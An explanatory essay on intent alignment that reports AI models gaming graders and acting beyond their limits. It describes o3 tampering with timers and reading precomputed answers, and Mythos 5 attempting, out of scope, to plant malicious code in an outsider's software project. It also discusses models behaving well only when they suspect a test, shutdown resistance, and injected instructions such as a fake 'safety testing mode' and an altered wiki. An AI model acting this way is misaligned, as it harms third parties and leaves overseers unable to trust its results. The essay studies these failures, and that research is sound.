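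Language models do not show that understanding an intention supplies the motive to act on it. After its initial training on text, a model can already represent a great deal about what people mean, but it tends to continue a request as a piece of writing instead of carrying it out. Developers have to train it further to make it a reliable assistant. Researchers have begun to test how well that further training holds up when ignoring the user's intention brings a higher score.

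### Models that could tell what the user wanted

Early programs that cheated could not recognize that they were doing something unintended. One that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners, for example, had no general information about what the objects in the game represented. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes newer models that could recognize when their behavior was unintended. METR, an independent evaluator, gave OpenAI's o3 a series of programming and research tasks and found that it exploited flaws in the scoring. When asked to write a fast program, o3 found the correct answer that the grader had already computed, interfered with the timer, and returned that answer.

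METR then asked o3 whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its exploits were in line with what users wanted. The same model could therefore fail because it misjudged the intention, or fail even though it could state the intention correctly.

If ignorance were the main cause, clearer instructions should have helped. METR tested several additions to the prompt for one task, running each version 20 times, and found that telling o3 to solve the task as intended or not to cheat made almost no difference. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares and Bensinger have worked, lists a cheating rate of 80% for the original prompt and 95% for a prompt that asked for only the methods the task's designer likely intended. The difference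 is 16 versus 19 runs out of 20, so it could be due to chance.

Cheating was rare overall. METR found it in 0.7% of o3's runs on one large set of tasks, but in every run on one task from another set. o3 could see the entire scoring function in the second set, which may have made cheating easier and made o3 more likely to think of it. METR also acknowledges that a model might treat such tests as a game in which clever exploits are fair. But o3 cheated in 14 of 20 runs even when the prompt described the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences. METR thought the model could probably tell the story was contrived, however.

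A more serious case came in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model was supposed to attack a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs it took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The testers had turned internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. AISI reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no real-world harm resulted.

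The technical report *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institute replayed this run in simulation. The researchers took the model's summary of its work so far and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person. They then either let the model carry on with the task or asked it about the situation. When asked, Mythos 5 usually answered after about four additions that an attack was harmful and out of scope. When left to carry on, it attacked in every observed run, even with all 16.

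An explicit prohibition worked much better than facts about the victim alone. When Järviniemi and colleagues also added a section telling the model not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs, though that is still too many. A system that acted on its users' intentions would not have needed the prohibition, since the facts already made clear that the attack was not part of its job.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, if asked, they would say that attacking would harm real people. This result depends partly on the question, since only three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their conduct when the researchers simply asked whether the maintainer was real.

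Mythos 5 doesn't quite fit Bensinger's description of a genie that knows and doesn't care. It often concluded, for bad reasons, that the maintainer was part of the simulation. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 types of clearly invalid justification, all of which favoured the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this a form of "motivated reasoning", probably driven by a tendency to complete the task, but they lacked the information about the model's training to be sure. Bostrom's argument separates an AI's beliefs from its goals. In Mythos 5, the tendency to complete the task seems to have distorted its beliefs about who would get hurt.

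The researchers also ran eight models through 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver an attack on an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, though GPT-6 Astra usually wrote in its reasoning that the results it was seeing were fabricated. Newer Claude models attempted attacks far less often, in 0.3% of runs for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. Their reasons for holding back were mainly that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, whereas Mythos 5 mostly cited practical obstacles.

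The newer models were also much more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment test, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognising the test. A model that held back only because it suspected a test would be acting like Bostrom's AI in chapter 8, which respects its makers' intentions only while they are watching.

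## Whose intention counts, and how far it should be extended

Suppose developers solve the problem of motive, and an AI reliably tries to do what people intend. The developers still have to decide whose intentions it should follow, and what it should do when those intentions give no guidance or when acting on them would hurt someone else.

In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined an AI as aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. The definition concerns the AI's motives, not its knowledge or ability. If an AI buys apples because it thinks its operator likes them, but she prefers oranges, Christiano still calls it aligned. Learning her preference would make it a better assistant but not more aligned. He admitted that "what the operator wants" is even harder to pin down than "trying".

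This is intent alignment, whereas value alignment means making an AI act on human values, whether or not anyone has given an instruction. The two can require different actions when a request is bad for other people. In one example from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's description of how its models should behave, a user wants help with a business plan for a tobacco company. An intent-aligned AI writes the plan, while a value-aligned AI also has to consider the future smokers.

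Wei Dai, a computer engineer, objected that Christiano's definition leaves out problems that are just as urgent. An AI that sincerely tries to help could give people so much power so quickly that their moral judgement can't keep up, or offer them persuasive but wrong moral arguments. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that a well-motivated AI would easily realise that it should help people understand their own values, and avoid drastic, irreversible actions until they did. Dai answered that giving this help is much harder than realising it is needed, and that an AI can't tell which actions are drastic without already knowing something about what matters to people.

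### Following instructions and checking first

Seth Herd, another alignment researcher, expects developers to choose intent alignment for the first AGIs. He thinks it is a better bet than value alignment, though pausing development would probably be wiser than either. In 2024 he called his version "do what I mean and check". The AI's central goal is to follow its principal's instructions as the principal meant them. Before it does anything major, it checks its understanding by predicting what the request would lead to and asking whether the principal wants that.

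Herd's model is a good employee. If the boss wants to sell more of one product, the employee doesn't do it by taking sales from another of the company's products. If the boss asks for a European division, the employee presents possible plans instead of committing the budget. An employee who is quite certain that the boss deep down wants a holiday may be right, but still asks before arranging one and leaves the decision to the boss.

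The main attraction is that nobody has to write down human values, or decide what the far future should look like, before switching the system on. The principal can also correct mistakes by asking the AI what it is trying to do, ordering it to stop, and retraining it. Herd therefore thinks an approximate understanding of instructions is enough to begin with. In 2024 he estimated that language models understood what people meant more than 90% of the time.

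There is also a commercial reason to expect this choice. Matthew Barnett pointed out in reply to Herd that customers want an AI that helps them, and few would pay for one that worked on whatever was best for humanity.

Herd's plan relies on an AI taking months or years to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If this took only days, its principal could not question and correct it along the way. Herd also accepts that asking an AI about its goals won't help if it is already deceiving people. Another of his readers objected that nobody can quickly check whether, for example, an alignment method will work on a superintelligence, so an AI could give the answer its principal wants to hear. Ordering the AI to tell the truth doesn't make the principal want to hear an unwelcome answer.

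In *Do what we mean vs. do what we say*, Shah (2018) suggested a different safeguard. He started from inverse reward design, a method in which the AI treats the goal its designers wrote down as evidence about the goal they had in mind, and estimates how likely each of many possible goals is. The method can fail badly if the true goal isn't among those possibilities.

Bostrom's rule for an AI that is unsure whether its programmers meant "smiles" or "wellbeing" has the same weakness. Suppose they meant neither, and wanted people to run their own lives. As evidence comes in, the AI may become certain of "wellbeing" because that is the closest option it has. It would then gain nothing by asking questions, and it would see an order to shut down as a mistake, because obeying would lose it the 50 points it expects from curing the disease.

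Shah proposed building a "do what we mean" core and adding a "do what we say" part for safety. The AI would shut down when told to, even if the core were completely sure that the operators were making a mistake. The core would have a reason to remove the safety part, and Shah's short post doesn't explain how to prevent that. He later grew less confident in the theory behind the distinction, but obeying a stop command literally is useful because it doesn't depend on how the AI interprets anyone's wishes.

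Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to join Anthropic, has argued that making an AI follow instructions safely leaves more room for error than giving it perfect values. He was replying to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares. Carlsmith accepts their point that a superintelligence pursuing slightly wrong values as hard as it can would probably produce a worthless future. For example, if its values were right except that they gave no weight to variety, it might fill the universe with copies of a single excellent experience.

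But that is a problem for an AI that steers the long-term future by its own values. Carlsmith wants an AI that follows instructions and rejects options such as resisting shutdown or seizing power. Its motives for rejecting them can be strange, as long as it rejects them in the situations it actually meets. He compares it to an image classifier that fails on odd pictures no human would misread but is still reliable enough to use.

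The comparison holds for ordinary mistakes, but the errors that matter most here happen in the few situations where an AI could do something terrible and get away with it. Developers can't safely recreate many of those situations, and when Mythos 5 met a version of one, it found bad reasons to attack. Carlsmith himself says that strange motives make an AI's behaviour in new situations harder to predict. He also worries that an AI with long-term goals would look for harmful plans that its scruples don't quite rule out. He considers it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with alien motives to turn down power, and wants people to stop doing so as soon as possible.

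### Herd's four problems

In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (Herd, 2025), Herd returned to his proposal. He was now less confident that it would be easy and more confident that developers would try it. He described four problems that would remain even if the training basically worked.

One is that an AI whose goal is to carry out its latest instruction has a reason to avoid getting another. If it is fetching coffee and someone tells it to do something else, the coffee won't arrive. Developers could make it care most about following the next instruction instead. It would then drop the coffee when told to, but it would resist being switched off, because an AI that is off can't follow the next instruction. Herd's answer is a ranked list of standing instructions:

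1. Shut down if told to.
2. Stay open to future instructions.
3. Carry out the latest instruction.

He suggests that the top item could also cover cases where the principal is missing or would probably want a shutdown.

| The AI's top priority | Response to "make tea instead" | Response to "shut down" |
|---|---|---|
| The latest instruction | Has a reason to resist | Has a reason to resist |
| The next instruction | Complies | Has a reason to resist |
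| Herd's ranked list | Complies | Complies |

Herd admits that this feels like "a clumsy hack", but notes that language models already handle several ranked goals fairly well. The ranking resolves the conflict between old and new orders, but it can go wrong if the AI applies it strictly. If staying open to instructions always comes before the coffee, even a tiny increase in the AI's chance of hearing the next order outweighs any amount of coffee, so the AI might spend all its effort guarding the microphone. Herd had described an extreme version in 2024, in which an AI takes over the world to make sure it can carry out every future command.

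The ranking also assumes that the AI knows who its principal is. Someone has to decide how it recognises that person, who takes over if they die, and what happens when members of a group give conflicting orders. Herd's greatest worry here is jailbreaking, wording a request so that a model ignores its restrictions. In 2025 he saw no real trend towards models resisting jailbreaks, and he feared that training a model more intensively to follow instructions would make it more likely to follow a stranger's. A separate system could watch for suspicious requests, but he doubted that any set of defences would be perfect.

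Even an AI that always recognises its principal will carry out a foolish or malicious order. This gets more dangerous as more people command AIs that can improve themselves, because whoever attacks first may win. Barnett expects competition between many AIs to keep any one from taking control, as competition between people and states has so far. Herd replies that people are roughly equal in ability, whereas an AI told to take over the world could first make itself much stronger. He thinks the only realistic remedy is for governments to take control of these AIs early and agree to limit their spread, as the United States and Russia did with nuclear weapons.

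The last problem is that developers train models not only to follow instructions but also to predict text, solve hard problems and refuse harmful requests. A model with memory can reason about how these aims fit together and remember its conclusions, which may change what it pursues in ways nobody planned. One commenter thought refusals would have to be replaced, because training a model to refuse gives it a reflex, and the number of ways to harm third parties will soon outgrow any list of forbidden actions. The model would instead have to weigh the effects on other people, which the commenter said requires value alignment. Herd agreed that developers might try to combine instruction-following with value alignment, and that the values could come to dominate, by accident or on purpose.

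Herd thinks it is probably better to make corrigibility the AI's only goal, as the researcher Max Harms proposes. This avoids the competing aims and the resistance to new orders, but it doesn't settle who the principals are or how many there should be. Herd still concentrates on instruction-following because he doubts developers will give up their current training methods.

### Whether intent alignment makes sense at all

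In October 2025 a critic on LessWrong argued that the idea was incoherent because every instruction in ordinary language is ambiguous, so the AI has to use its own judgement or ask. If it asks, the answer will be ambiguous too, and at some point it has to stop asking and act. Instructions also conflict, as when someone wants code that is both fast and easy to maintain but hasn't said how much speed to give up. And if a developer asks for something with consequences they would find horrible, the AI shouldn't simply deliver it.

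To get all this right, the critic argued, the AI needs an ever fuller picture of what its developers value, including what they would want on reflection. If the AI takes this far enough, it is in effect carrying out their CEV, and if it stops short, it will sooner or later do something they didn't want. This is close to Bostrom's full-circle argument, but it starts from everyday instructions instead of a single final goal.

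The critic's best example is a disgruntled programmer who hijacks the channel through which the developers send instructions. If the AI obeys the programmer, either it can't recognise a hijacking or it cares about the messages it receives rather than what its developers want. If it ignores the programmer, it must have some other way of working out what the developers want, which they will find harder to inspect than the official channel.

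Herd conceded that people have few long-term intentions, so aligning an AI with them is "pretty much incoherent". He meant only following one person's instructions, in the short term, as that person intended them. The critic answered that the hijacking is a short-term problem too, and that an AI that could reliably see through every such trick would be hard to tell apart from one that was either aligned for the long term or very dangerous.

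Herd's narrower idea makes sense, because people have short-term intentions that others can get right or wrong. When a bank clerk receives a strange transfer order from the manager's account, the clerk can ring the manager. The clerk needs to know who the manager is and what normal orders look like, but not what the manager would want after years of reflection. An AI could likewise freeze and contact the developers another way, instead of obeying or ignoring the hijacker. The developers can inspect the rule for when to do this, even if they can't fully inspect the judgement that makes the AI suspicious.

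This works only when waiting does little harm and there is someone legitimate to ask. If the developers disagree among themselves, or the programmer does have authority over the system, the AI needs rules about who can overrule whom. It can't derive those rules from their intentions, because the dispute is about whose intentions count.

The critic is right that following instructions well takes a lot of knowledge about people's values, and more of it when the task is longer or leaves the AI more freedom. But knowing what someone would want is different from having permission to act on it, as when Herd's employee knows that the boss wants a holiday. Under CEV the AI would simply act, whereas an AI that checks can warn people and let them choose, as Yudkowsky advised. Intent alignment therefore needs much of the understanding that CEV needs, but that doesn't make them the same goal. They become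 harder to separate when an AI works for years on decisions its principals can't follow, because the principals then have little idea what they are approving.

The two kinds of alignment also differ on the regrettable request. If an AI that only follows intent explains the horrible consequences and the developer still wants to go ahead, it will comply. For it to refuse, it would need a limit that doesn't come from the developer's intentions.

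### How OpenAI tells its models to read intent

AI companies already put such limits in writing. OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and minimising harm. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to judge well in situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls faithfulness to intent the foundation of its approach, and that a new subsection covers how models should use past conversations and memories to work out what people want. *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that the new edition also adds a principle of cooperating when people monitor, correct or stop a model. This principle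 resembles the top two items on Herd's list.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The October 2025 edition is therefore still a good guide to how the approach works, though OpenAI has since reworded parts of it.

That edition told the model to consider the intent and context behind an instruction as well as its literal wording. The model should assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person wants, so that it doesn't have to ask trivial questions. But it should not pursue goals that the instructions neither state nor logically require. For example, if a user is having trouble with a colleague, the model can suggest what to say but must never message the colleague on its own initiative. OpenAI applied the same limit to its own mission of benefiting humanity.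 The model should keep that mission in mind when interpreting the rules but not pursue it unless someone tells it to.

When a request is unclear, the model should usually make a safe guess and state its assumptions. It should lean towards asking before any costly action if the instruction doesn't fit what the user otherwise seems to want, may contain a slip such as a missing "not", or comes from an unclear source. For longer jobs, the user and the model agree in advance on what it may do, what it may spend and when it must pause. The model may not go beyond this agreement, even if doing so seems to be in the user's best interest. In one example, a user asks the model to book a business trip to London, and it proposes a budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour deadline before booking anything. OpenAI warned against asking too often, because users might get into the habit of approving everything. OpenAI's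 *Model Release Notes* (2026) dates these rules for longer jobs to September 2025, after the company had released an agent that could act in the world.

A user's intention doesn't always take priority. OpenAI ranked its own fixed rules first, followed by its adjustable rules, the instructions of the developer who builds an application, and the user's instructions. A maths tutor whose developer has told it not to give away answers should keep giving hints even if a student tells it to ignore that instruction. The fixed rules mostly forbid things, such as contributing to catastrophic risks or directly causing physical harm, and no message can override them. If two of them conflict, the model should default to doing nothing. The tobacco company's plan breaks none of these rules, so the model should help with it.

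This ranking limits what a hijacker can gain. In one of OpenAI's examples, a message in the company's own channel announces a "safety testing mode" with no safety rules, and the model still refuses a request that breaks a fixed rule. In another, a user asks the model to follow the security instructions on a company wiki, which an attacker has altered to include turning off two-factor authentication and giving outsiders administrative access. The model asks the user to confirm before changing anything. The rules give no protection against someone who can retrain the model.

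The Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, which they don't always do. In October 2026 the company said that its current models did not yet fully meet the new version and that it was exploring new ways to train them, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026). The article compares the Spec to Anthropic's constitution, the written principles it uses to guide its models.

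Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The older wiki example has the same weakness, because the orders to switch off security make it obvious that they come from an attacker. A disgruntled programmer who knew the company well would send instructions that looked routine.
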